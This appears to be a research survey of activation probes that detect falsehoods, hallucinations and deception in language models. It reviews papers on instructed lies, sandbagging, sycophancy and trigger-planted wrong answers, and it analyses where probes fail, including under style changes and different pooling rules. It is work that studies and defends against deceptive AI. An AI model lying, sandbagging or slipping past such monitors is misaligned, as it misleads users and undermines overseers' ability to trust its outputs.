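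Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Each answer contained two claims, so that the wrong answers were partly true. One wrong answer correctly says that the French capital is on the Seine but then calls it London. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, marked which tokens made the wrong answers false. Of about 150 wrong answers, the researcher discarded roughly 10% because Haiku had left out tokens and roughly 30% because it had marked nothing as false, which left around 100.

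The researcher fed the answers to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, recorded the activations after layer 12, and trained linear probes in four ways:

- on the mean activation across the answer
- on the activation at the last token
- on every token, giving each one the label of the whole answer
- on every token with its own label, which was 1 for the false words and 0 for everything else, including every token of the correct answers

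The mean and last-token probes classified whole answers about equally well. The probe trained with the answer's label on every token did badly, because when a correct and a wrong answer start with the same words, those words have identical activations but opposite labels.

The probe trained on word-by-word labels scored the wrong words high and the other words low on most of the held-out answers shown in the post, though it missed the errors in answers about Warsaw and Sofia. The mean probe's token scores were diffuse, and its highest score tended to fall on the same token in the correct and the wrong answer. The word-label probe's token scores also classified whole statements better than the mean probe did, even though it was trained on 114 labelled statements and the mean probe on more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so chance may explain part of this difference.

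This is closer to a falsehood signal than the exact-answer result, because one probe had to give low scores to the true words. Locating the answer wasn't enough, since "Paris" in the correct answer was labeled 0.

However, the probe might have succeeded by finding surprising words. "London" is an improbable word after a mention of the Seine, and the experiment doesn't seem to have included anything like Marks and Tegmark's negated statements to rule this out. It also lacked a control with the labels shifted by one token, which would show whether such a probe can learn to mark almost any position. The data came from one narrow format, and the researcher used the test set to choose a training setting. On a handful of statements in another format, the probe worked only partly. It also misfired on some numbers and on names of several tokens.

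The main limitation for studying lying is that Claude wrote the text. Qwen did not generate "London", so its activations could contain at most a signal that the word was wrong, not an intention to mislead.

### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained token-level probes on far more data, and on text the models had written themselves. They looked for hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported details. They labelled entities, such as names, dates and citations, rather than whole claims, because entities have clear boundaries. They asked models for long answers with as many specifics as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two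 as hallucinated, so they probably mislabelled some true but obscure details.

The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

An entity is often longer than the mistake in it. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training therefore combined two kinds of error:

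loss = (1 − ω) × (error over all tokens) + ω × (error of the highest-scoring token in each entity)

The researchers raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. At first, the probe had to give every token of an invented entity a high score. By the end, one high-scoring token was enough, so the probe could learn which part of the entity to mark. For supported entities, even the highest-scoring token had to have a low score.

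The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. The first three rows are measures of the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. The method in the last row, LoRA, adds small trainable components to the model's own layers.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
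| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The linear probe is better evidence of what the model represents, because LoRA training changes the model. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results on long answers, and the LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.90 on three other models. The maths result is notable because the probes were trained on invented entities, which mathematical solutions don't contain.

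Most of these scores compare invented entities with supported ones, using the highest token score in each. They don't measure how often the probe flags the words between entities. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe detected about 65% of the invented ones in long factual answers. When the researchers used probe scores to stop a model from answering, reducing false answers meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct ones.

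Two other papers suggest that a linear score at one token misses some information. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better token-level detection with non-linear probes. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) outperformed single-token probes by reading all layers and tokens together. Combining many weak signals would help even if each token carried some information, so this result doesn't show that hallucination is a property of the whole response rather than of individual tokens.

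Uncertainty is the main alternative explanation for the signal at invented words. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used responses from four models with the hallucinated passages already marked. They used only measures computed from the models' predictions, not activations. The entropy of the prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens, identified the first token of a hallucinated passage with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The models seem to be uncertain when they start to invent something, and then to continue fluently from the invention.

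On long answers, Obeso and colleagues' probes clearly beat measures of the spread of the model's predictions, so they must detect something more. But that could still be another sign that the model doesn't know the answer. Earlier work, which Obeso and colleagues cite, found directions in activations that indicate whether a model knows an entity.

Their tests across models suggest that the signal does not reflect intention. A probe built on one model could detect hallucinations in text from another, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's text. The probed model only reads the other model's text, so it has no access to what the writing model believed or intended. Its activations can show only how the text compares with its own knowledge. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better on text from every model.

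The method also has trouble when no single word makes a claim false. Many false claims relate real things wrongly, such as crediting a real author with somebody else's book, so there is no invented entity to mark. "The gearbox is fine", said of a faulty gearbox, is a false claim of this kind. The labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases.

### When the falsehood comes earlier in a conversation

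If the signal of a falsehood sits at particular words, a probe that reads only the end of a conversation should work less well when other text follows the false statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested this on Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations in three formats, each ending with an assistant making the statement. They then made longer versions by adding unrelated talk after the statement. They use "lie" only as shorthand for a falsehood, since they wrote the conversations in advance.

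The probes read the activation at the last token. Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to short conversations that ended on the falsehood, but very poorly to longer ones. Training on short conversations instead didn't help. The formats differed in more than length, but transfer to every longer format was poor in both models.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that the small talk weakened the last token's attention to the falsehood. They therefore ended every conversation, in training and in testing, with a fixed request that the model consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly, though transfer between some of the short formats became slightly worse. A control request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ending every conversation the same way, and the rest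 seems to come from the question about truth.

These results can be reconciled with von Klinski and colleagues' finding that a probe at the end-of-turn marker separates true from false answers very well, because in that study the marker came directly after a short answer. Together the two results suggest that attention carries information about a falsehood forward to nearby tokens, but doesn't reliably carry it in the same form to the end of a longer exchange. This counts against a lasting state that any probe could read at any later token. It is compatible with a signal at the false words themselves, but Ichmoukhamedov and Martens didn't read the activations there.

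Adding a question about truth and lies also changes what the probe measures, because the last activation may then hold the model's new judgement of the conversation rather than a trace left when the assistant spoke. That might be good enough for a detector, which could add the question to a copy of the transcript, but it is weak evidence of what the model represented while writing the falsehood. The method is also not ready for use on single conversations, because the researchers first subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which requires a batch of similar conversations.

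### Telling a lie from a mistake

All of these probes were trained on labels for false, wrong or unsupported text. A high score at "fine" could mean that the model represents the statement as false, that it is guessing, or that the word is improbable. Only the first would distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, but it would also apply when the model quotes a falsehood.

An experiment could test for a lie signal by keeping the words the same and varying what the model believes and whether it asserts those words. Suppose the gearbox is faulty and the sales agent writes "the gearbox is fine" in four situations. The table shows in which situations each kind of signal should appear at the word "fine".

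| Situation | Lie signal | Falsehood signal | Mark of guesswork |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has read a report of the fault and hides it | High | High | Low |
| It has read a report that wrongly clears the gearbox | Low | Low | Low |
| It has seen no report and makes something up | Low | Low | High |
| It has read a report of the fault, and quotes the last owner's claim in order to correct it | Low | High | Low |

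If the report and the conversation are word for word the same, the agent's activations are identical whether the gearbox is sound or the agent is mistaken. No probe could detect that mistake, so one that appeared to would have to be picking up some other difference in the data.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison. It would need statements the model wrote itself and a separate test of what the model believed. An easier first step would be to run an existing hallucination probe on lies about facts the model knows well, such as the capital of France. If the probe mainly tracks ignorance, its scores should stay low on these lies.

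## What probes learn from models told to lie

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to tell it to. The instruction then supplies the label, so researchers can produce as many examples as they like without judging each answer. Many deception probes are trained on such data, and they may have learned to detect either lying or only the instruction to lie.

Instructed falsehoods seem to be lies in the sense used here. *Confidently Deceptive* told three open-weight models to answer incorrectly and to rate, in the same reply, how likely their answer was to be correct. The average ratings for deceptive answers were between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B were shown the same answers in a fresh conversation without the instruction, their ratings were equally low on one benchmark and rose to only between 0.07 and 0.27 on the other two. The models' assessment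 that their answers were false was therefore mostly stable.

This may not hold when models produce falsehoods in other ways. The same study examined models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female first name. Across six combinations of model and trigger, the average rating of the false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87.

### The instruction-pair recipe

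The most common method for training a deception probe builds on a dataset of paired instructions from Zou and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it for their probe of strategic deception, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the steps. A researcher presents a short factual statement to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "dishonest" in place of "honest". The researcher records the activations at all but the last five tokens of the reply and trains a linear probe on them to predict which instruction preceded it.

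The last tokens are discarded so that the probe cannot use the truth of the statement. In a statement about blue whales, the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest".

Because each statement x appears in both classes, nothing that depends only on its words can help the probe. The average difference between the classes at a token t is

difference = average over statements of [h_t(dishonest, x) − h_t(honest, x)]

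and anything that the two activations share because they have the same words cancels out. What is left is the effect of the instruction, which attention has carried forward into the reply.

The labels also make the probe more likely to learn a lasting state. Every token after the dishonest instruction is labelled "dishonest", including "The" and "whale". A pattern present from the first word helps the probe classify all these tokens, while one that appeared only at the word completing a lie would help with at most one token per statement, which the recipe usually discards. Giving every token the same label works better here than in the April 2025 experiment with London and the Seine, because the instruction comes first and the activations can already differ at the first word.

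The training set contains no lies, because the model did not write the statements and a fragment such as "The blue whale is the" asserts nothing. A probe trained this way could still detect lies if a model enters a similar state when it lies of its own accord. But the probe's high scores across a whole response are weak evidence that models lack a signal at the false word, since the probe could not have learned such a signal from this training set.

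### Intent or instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that these probes capture an intention to deceive. Its evidence comes from 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The probes differed in the instruction pair, the set of statements, the tokens and the layer. Some instruction pairs were generic, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Always tell lies", and others covered particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment.

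| Choice made in training | Share of variance in AUROC, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance in AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The paper argues that a new set of statements changes only the content of the training data, while a new instruction changes the kind of intention. Because changing the instruction matters far more, it concludes that the probes must be detecting intention. But a new instruction also puts different words in the prompt, and the instruction pair would also matter most if a probe detected lingering traces of those words. The percentages also depend on how widely each choice varied. The statement sets differed in topic and logical form but were all factual claims, and none of the token choices singled out the word that completes a statement.

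The choice of tokens had little effect, even though the options included both the first five tokens of the reply and the formatting tokens of the chat template. The pattern is therefore probably spread across many tokens, as one would expect of a lasting state or a trace of the instruction.

Tests on the model's own responses give a better idea of what the probes detect. The default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something, but only 0.518 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. It scored 0.374 on roughly 200 MASK responses about well-known facts.

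If the probe only detected pressure to deceive in the prompt, it should score about 0.5 on this dataset, because the honest answers also come from prompts that press the model to lie. That last number is below 0.5, so something else must have made honest answers look more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that the probe may respond to a truthful answer where the role calls for a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues' results raised a similar possibility, that a probe may track disobedience.

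Other instruction pairs did better on the same responses. A pair about giving the more convenient answer "even if it's not accurate" raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset using the test results raised the mean over all ten to 0.797, while a single pair chosen beforehand reached 0.721. The differences between pairs are at least partly systematic. When the researchers picked the best of 16 pairs on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance.

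Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained a usable difference between lies and honest answers, and the default probe failed because its direction matched that difference poorly. However, a probe trained on a single dataset can also exploit quirks of that dataset.

A more direct test compares instructed lies that succeeded with those that failed. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. The models wrote the answers themselves, and the probes read the last token. When told to answer falsely, the models included the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of their responses. A probe that detected lies should score these failed lies much lower than actual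 lies. But on the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe separated actual lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 1.000, and failed lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

The sorting was crude because it only searched each reply for the text of the expected answer. One reply correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II but was counted as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Errors like this blur the comparison, but they don't easily explain why the probe was nearly perfect on both groups. If the probe had classified many answers as honest, the second score would have been much lower.

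Kumar thinks this favours the view that the probe recognises the instruction, but notes that an intention to deceive could also be present when the lie fails. For example, a sales agent told to lie might blurt out that the gearbox is cracked and then try to play it down. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change the model's intention while keeping the deceptive instruction in the context, perhaps by cancelling that instruction in the next sentence. For now, the instruction seems the simpler explanation of Kumar's result. It doesn't explain the 0.374 by itself, so the probes probably detect other things as well.

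### What shows before the answer

All of this concerns activations at tokens of the reply or after it. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, read the last token before the model answers. They showed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and asked for a verdict of "True" or "False". The instructions described the assistant as honest, described it as dishonest and told it to judge incorrectly, or mentioned neither. On simple affirmative statements, the dishonest instruction cut Llama's accuracy from 97% to 10%. (Not every model was so obedient. Mistral-7B stayed at 92%.)

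Linear probes predicted the coming verdict well under all three instructions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Information that determines the answer is therefore present before the model starts writing it. A probe that uses this information predicts the answer but doesn't detect lying, because "False" is a lie in response to a true statement about Tokyo and an honest answer to a statement that puts Chicago in Canada.

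It is also unclear whether the probes detect a planned answer or the truth of the statement. When a model follows an instruction to judge incorrectly, its verdict is always the opposite of what it represents as true, so a probe could predict the verdict by detecting the truth and reversing it. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the fact and switches the answer in later layers. This is plausible, but they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and each could have learned a different rule for predicting the verdict. It would help to test the probe from the honest condition on the dishonest one. If it mostly predicted the opposite of the model's verdicts, it would be detecting truth.

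They also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that change with the instruction. At each layer, they averaged the features over all statements for each instruction and compared the averages. In Llama, the honest and dishonest averages diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16. The honest and neutral averages stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

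A few features changed a great deal. On a varied set of factual claims, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, while one at layer 32 was active under the dishonest instruction and not under the honest one. Long and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers suppress the truth and later ones promote the false answer. Nobody altered these features to test whether they affect the answers. The features might instead represent the meaning of "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", which appear only in the dishonest instruction. Adding "honest" and "truthful" to the neutral prompt made little difference, which partly addresses this concern. A better control would be a prompt that contains the words about deception but asks for the right answer, such as a request to catch out a dishonest assistant.

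### One direction or many

If a single direction carried all the information about lying, removing it from the activations would leave a new probe with nothing to find. Iterative null-space projection tests this. The researcher trains a linear probe, scales its weights to a vector u of length 1, and removes the part of every activation that lies along u:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The researcher then trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until the probes do no better than chance. The number of rounds is the number of usable directions.

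*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on six Qwen models, including two that DeepSeek had trained further for reasoning. Each model wrote short persuasive arguments for the right or the wrong option in multiple-choice questions. Probes on the last token did no better than chance for the smallest models, reached 70–80% accuracy for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% for the larger DeepSeek model. Averaging over tokens lowered accuracy. Null-space projection yielded about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

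This setup improves on the instruction-pair recipe because the prompts in the two classes differ only in the option the model must defend, so no word such as "dishonest" gives the label away. A probe must pick up whether the option is right, or something about how the model argues for it. Either is closer to a falsehood signal than to a lasting deceptive state. But Boxo and colleagues report no separate test of whether each model knew the right answer, so the small models may have shown no signal because they didn't know when they were defending a wrong option. Arguing for an assigned side is also more like a debating exercise than an attempt to mislead, and Boxo and colleagues themselves doubt that the setup captures true deception.

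Probes can find a hundred directions that separate lies from honest answers even if the model has far fewer mechanisms of deception. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and lying adds 1 to both. The second number is twice as noisy, so the best probe relies mostly on the first, with weights (1, 0.25). After the researcher removes that direction, lies and honest answers still differ by about 0.73 along the remaining one. A second probe can therefore detect lying too, although lying had only one effect on the activation. With thousands of numbers, researchers can repeat this process many times. Arguments for right and wrong options may also differ in several ordinary ways, such as how much evidence they cite, and each difference could add another direction.

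The 16 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each for a particular kind of deception, seem to capture far fewer distinct patterns. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores to the same responses, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The others formed two looser groups, except for the probe for counterfeit evidence, which fit into none of the groups.

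Kumar compared four accounts of how the signal might be arranged, using Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The datasets covered false answers to factual questions, role-play that required deception, and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief. (The last came from a benchmark other than Ren and colleagues' MASK, in spite of a similar name.)

| Account | What it claims | What it predicts | Kumar's verdict |
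|---|---|---|---|
| Line | One direction separates honest from deceptive answers of every kind | A probe trained on one dataset scores at least 0.90 on the others | Rejected |
| Subspace | Different kinds of deception use different directions within a small set | Several directions work better than one, and stand out from chance | Weakly supported |
| Cone | Deceptive directions fan out to one side, and their opposites are not deceptive | Activations spread out unevenly, more to one side | Undecided |
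| Entropy proxy | Probes measure how uncertain the model's predictions are | Probe scores follow entropy closely, and fail once it is removed | Rejected |

On answers to factual questions like those they were trained on, the linear probes scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on every model. A linear probe scores every answer along one direction, given by its weights, so a single direction was enough within this dataset. Kumar rejects the single-direction account partly because a probe restricted to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while one with five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. That doesn't count against a single direction, because the first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and there is no reason to expect it to be the best one for detecting lies.

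The evidence against a universal line comes from testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on the answers that contradict beliefs. Some probes transferred much better, such as the role-play probe on the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.874 on factual questions. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that suited the target dataset. This didn't help on average, but the averages in that analysis don't match the main transfer results.

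These failures show that the probes learned different things, but not necessarily that the models lie in different ways. Each dataset used its own prompts to produce deception, and probes that learned traces of those prompts would fail on each other's data even if the models represented every lie in the same way.

Kumar's direct test for a subspace found nothing, and probably couldn't have found anything. For each question, it takes the difference d between the deceptive and the honest activation, and compares the spread of these differences with their spread after randomly reversing some of their signs. The usual measure of spread is

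spread = average of ddᵀ − mmᵀ

where m is the average difference. Reversing the sign of d leaves ddᵀ unchanged and tends to shrink m. If Kumar reversed whole vectors, as the description suggests, the randomised data will nearly always have at least as much spread as the real data. A consistent direction for lying makes m larger and so makes the real data look less impressive. In all eight comparisons that Kumar reports, the largest component of the real data was no larger than the chance threshold, as this would predict. The result therefore says little about whether such a subspace exists.

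### Changes of style

Kumar tested whether probes trained on factual questions still worked when the models answered in eight styles, such as those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a five-year-old child. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 on the smallest model, 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 0.609 on the second largest, and 0.485, no better than chance, on the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar's explanation is that the probes had partly learned differences in style between honest and false answers, and that larger models overwrite these differences more thoroughly because they follow style instructions better.

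A second experiment trained probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The table gives mean AUROCs on the four unseen styles.

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain answers, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Trained on plain answers, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Trained on plain answers and four other styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

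Kumar credits the varied training data with the recovery, but it seems to account for only part of it. On the larger model, a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 in the second experiment, which used layer 34 instead of layer 27. So most of the improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 came without new training data. The smaller model shows a similar jump between the experiments, and Kumar doesn't explain it. Varied training did help, most clearly on sarcastic answers, where the AUROC on the larger model rose from 0.793 to 0.932.

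Every prompt in this test still began with an instruction to answer honestly or to give a false answer. A probe that had learned to recognise these instructions in any style would pass, so the repair doesn't show whether the probes detect intent.

### Uncertainty as an explanation

Another possibility is that instructed lying makes a model less certain about what to write, and the probes measure that uncertainty. Kumar estimated the entropy of the model's predictions at the probed layer with the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into a prediction of the next token. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between entropy and probe score never exceeded 0.454 in size, and its sign varied. Removing the part of the activations associated with entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes can't have been relying on this measure.

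That measure covers only the last token of the response, and a model could be uncertain when it chooses the false word but certain a sentence later. *Confidently Deceptive* instead averaged entropy over the whole response. On 100 ethically charged scenarios, the average for GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.76 nats under a neutral instruction to between 0.92 and 0.99 under instructions to state a falsehood. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 1.11 to between 0.98 and 1.05. A detector that treated high uncertainty as a sign of lying would therefore, on average, rate Qwen's neutral responses as more likely to be lies than its instructed falsehoods.

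Uncertainty also detected deception inconsistently when models had not been told to lie. The study used low average token probability to distinguish deceptive from other responses on a benchmark of conflicting incentives, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, depending on the model. Uncertainty is therefore unlikely to explain the results of deception probes in general. However, neither study measured uncertainty at the specific words that make an answer false, and averaging over a long response could hide a brief rise there.

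*Confidently Deceptive* also trained a different kind of probe, on activations from models judging their own finished responses. At the token just before the model's verdict, the probe separated deceptive from other responses with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The researchers then applied the same direction to activations recorded while the model wrote the responses. In matched pairs, the deceptive response got the higher score 66–69% of the time, but random directions often did as well or better. The top 5% of them reached at least 73% for Qwen and 82% for GPT-OSS.

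A model can therefore represent a response as deceptive when asked to judge it, but there is no clear evidence that the same representation was active while the model wrote it. But these scores came from activations averaged over the whole response, so a strong signal at two or three false words could have been lost among hundreds of ordinary ones.

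## From token scores to a verdict on a whole response

The sales agent's reply about the gearbox is about twenty tokens long, so a probe gives it about twenty scores. To judge whether the whole reply is a lie, a detector has to combine these scores into one number, which researchers call pooling. The pooling rule affects which signals the detector can find. Averaging can hide a few high scores, while taking the highest score can miss a weak signal present at every token. Comparing pooling rules on the same responses may therefore help show where the signal is.

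### The rules

Let s_t = w·h_t + b be the score at token t of a response with T tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six rules for turning token scores into one score for the whole response.

| Rule | Score for the response | Tokens that count |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_T) / T | All, equally |
| Last token | s_T | The last one |
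| Maximum | The largest of s_1, …, s_T | The highest-scoring one |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average over any run of 40 tokens | The highest-scoring passage |
| Softmax | Σ a_t s_t, where a_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ_u exp(s_u/φ) | All, but high scores count more |
| Attention | Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_u exp(q·h_u) | Whichever ones training favours |

In softmax pooling, a very small φ gives nearly the maximum of the token scores, and a very large φ gives nearly their mean. In attention pooling, training finds a vector q that determines each token's weight and a vector v that determines its score. The weights a_t are positive and add up to 1. They are part of the probe and are separate from the model's own attention heads.

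For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores. A probe trained on average activations can therefore score individual tokens, but its training did not make those scores precise.

### A worked example

Suppose an honest response has 100 tokens, and their scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the 100 scores has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, while the highest score is typically about 2.5.

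Now suppose three tokens state a lie and score 4 on average. The mean rises by 3 × 4/100 = 0.12, or only 1.2 standard errors, while the maximum rises from about 2.5 to nearly 5. If instead every token scores 0.5 higher, as might happen in a lasting deceptive state, the mean rises by 5 standard errors, but the maximum rises by only 0.5, not much more than it varies between honest responses. The table gives the resulting AUROCs, assuming the last token isn't one of the three that state the lie.

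| Pooling rule | Three tokens score 4 | Every token scores 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | Above 0.99 |
| Maximum | Above 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Last token | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The signal is therefore probably concentrated in a few words if the maximum token score clearly works better than the mean, and probably spread across the response if the mean clearly works better.

Correlated noise weakens this inference. The scores in a real response tend to move together, for example because the topic or style raises all of them. If any two token scores have a correlation of ρ, then

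variance of the mean = (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T

With 100 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.46 instead of 0.1, because averaging can't remove noise that all the tokens share. A rise of 0.5 at every token then equals only 1.1 standard deviations. The mean's AUROC falls to about 0.78 and the maximum's to about 0.73, so a state that covered the whole response would give the mean only a slight advantage over the maximum.

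If lies tend to be longer than honest answers, their maximum scores will tend to be higher even without any lie signal. With normally distributed noise, the highest of 1,000 scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, against 2.5 for 100 scores. Attention can also copy a mark from one word to later ones, so better results from the mean show only where the signal is readable, which may not be where it arose. Researchers often train a separate probe for each pooling rule, so differences in results could come from either the probe or the rule. It would be cleaner to keep one probe and change only the pooling.

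A mean of scores also misses patterns that exist only across tokens, such as the earlier example of two values that differ in deceptive responses and match in honest ones. Their variance would reveal the pattern, since it is 1 when the values differ and 0 when they match. Goodfire extends this idea to whole activations with *covariance pooling* and reports that the method strongly outperformed averaging, though on models of DNA rather than text.

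### Comparisons on real text

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. On Llama 3.3 70B, attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and using only the last token consistently did badly. Their explanation, which is similar to that of the worked example, is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the three best rules take every token into account. The maximum came close on one medical dataset, where McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may reveal the stakes. With small training sets, the mean was the strongest rule.

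*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* makes a similar comparison for deception on Llama-3.1-8B. It builds its deception probes with the instruction-pair recipe, using a system prompt that describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and then tests them on two other datasets. In AI Liar, the same prewritten answer is honest in one scenario and deceptive in another. For example, a salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the scenario reveals whether that is true. In the role-play dataset, the scenario stays the same and the answers differ.

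The study also trains probes for sycophancy, or deferring to the user's opinion. A professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant agrees or gives the right answer. Agreement counts as sycophantic only if the professor is wrong. Every sycophantic reply in this dataset is therefore false and every other reply is true, so the probes are in effect trained to detect falsehoods.

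The table gives AUROCs. The weights of the difference-of-means probes are the average activation of one class minus that of the other. The remaining probes use logistic regression.

| Probe and pooling | Persona pairs | AI Liar | Role-play | Sycophancy about arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.802 |
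| Logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, mean | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.825 |
| Logistic, attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.861 |

The mean works better than the last token on the persona pairs and AI Liar, but the last token works better on sycophancy. The study attributes the sycophancy result to averaging, which dilutes the difference between replies that share a template and differ only near the end. This explanation fits the worked example. The datasets largely determined these results, because activations can differ from the first token onward in the persona pairs, but only near the end in two replies to the same professor. The comparison is a useful check that pooling can locate a signal whose position is already known, but it doesn't show where models mark their own lies.

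Role-play is the most informative of the four tests because neither the context nor a template determines where the honest and deceptive answers differ, but its results don't clearly favor either the mean or the last token. Averaging the token scores works better with logistic regression. Using the last token works slightly better with the difference of means, but there the confidence intervals overlap. All five probes are fairly weak on this dataset, and the model wrote none of the answers.

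The study also shows token scores for one statement under the deceptive and the honest persona. Like the rest of the persona data, the statement is cut off five words before its end, so it contains no false word at which a score could peak. The truncated statements typically have only about six tokens to score. Any difference between the scores under the two personas could be just a trace of the persona, like the trace of the instruction in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

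The weights of an attention probe might give a more direct answer. In one sycophantic reply, the probe put 0.38 of its total weight on the word that repeated the professor's error. The replies the study prints have 11 to 14 tokens, so equal weights would be below 0.1 each. The probe had evidently learned to give extra weight to the word that made the reply false. But this is a single example, and the study reports no such weights for deception.

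A token with a high weight a_t can still add little to the score, because its contribution is a_t (v·h_t). Learned weights may also be concentrated on fewer tokens than the information is. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that, in small story-writing models, softmax pooling with a learned vector often concentrated on a single token. One check would be to remove the token with the highest weight, retrain the probe and measure how much its AUROC falls.

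### An experiment on answer format

In September 2026, a researcher posted an experiment showing how much pooling can matter. The researcher's earlier probes, trained on role-playing responses and tested on sandbagging responses, tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones on all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Averaging over the whole response may have caused this, since the role-playing data was free dialogue and the sandbagging data was structured multiple-choice answers.

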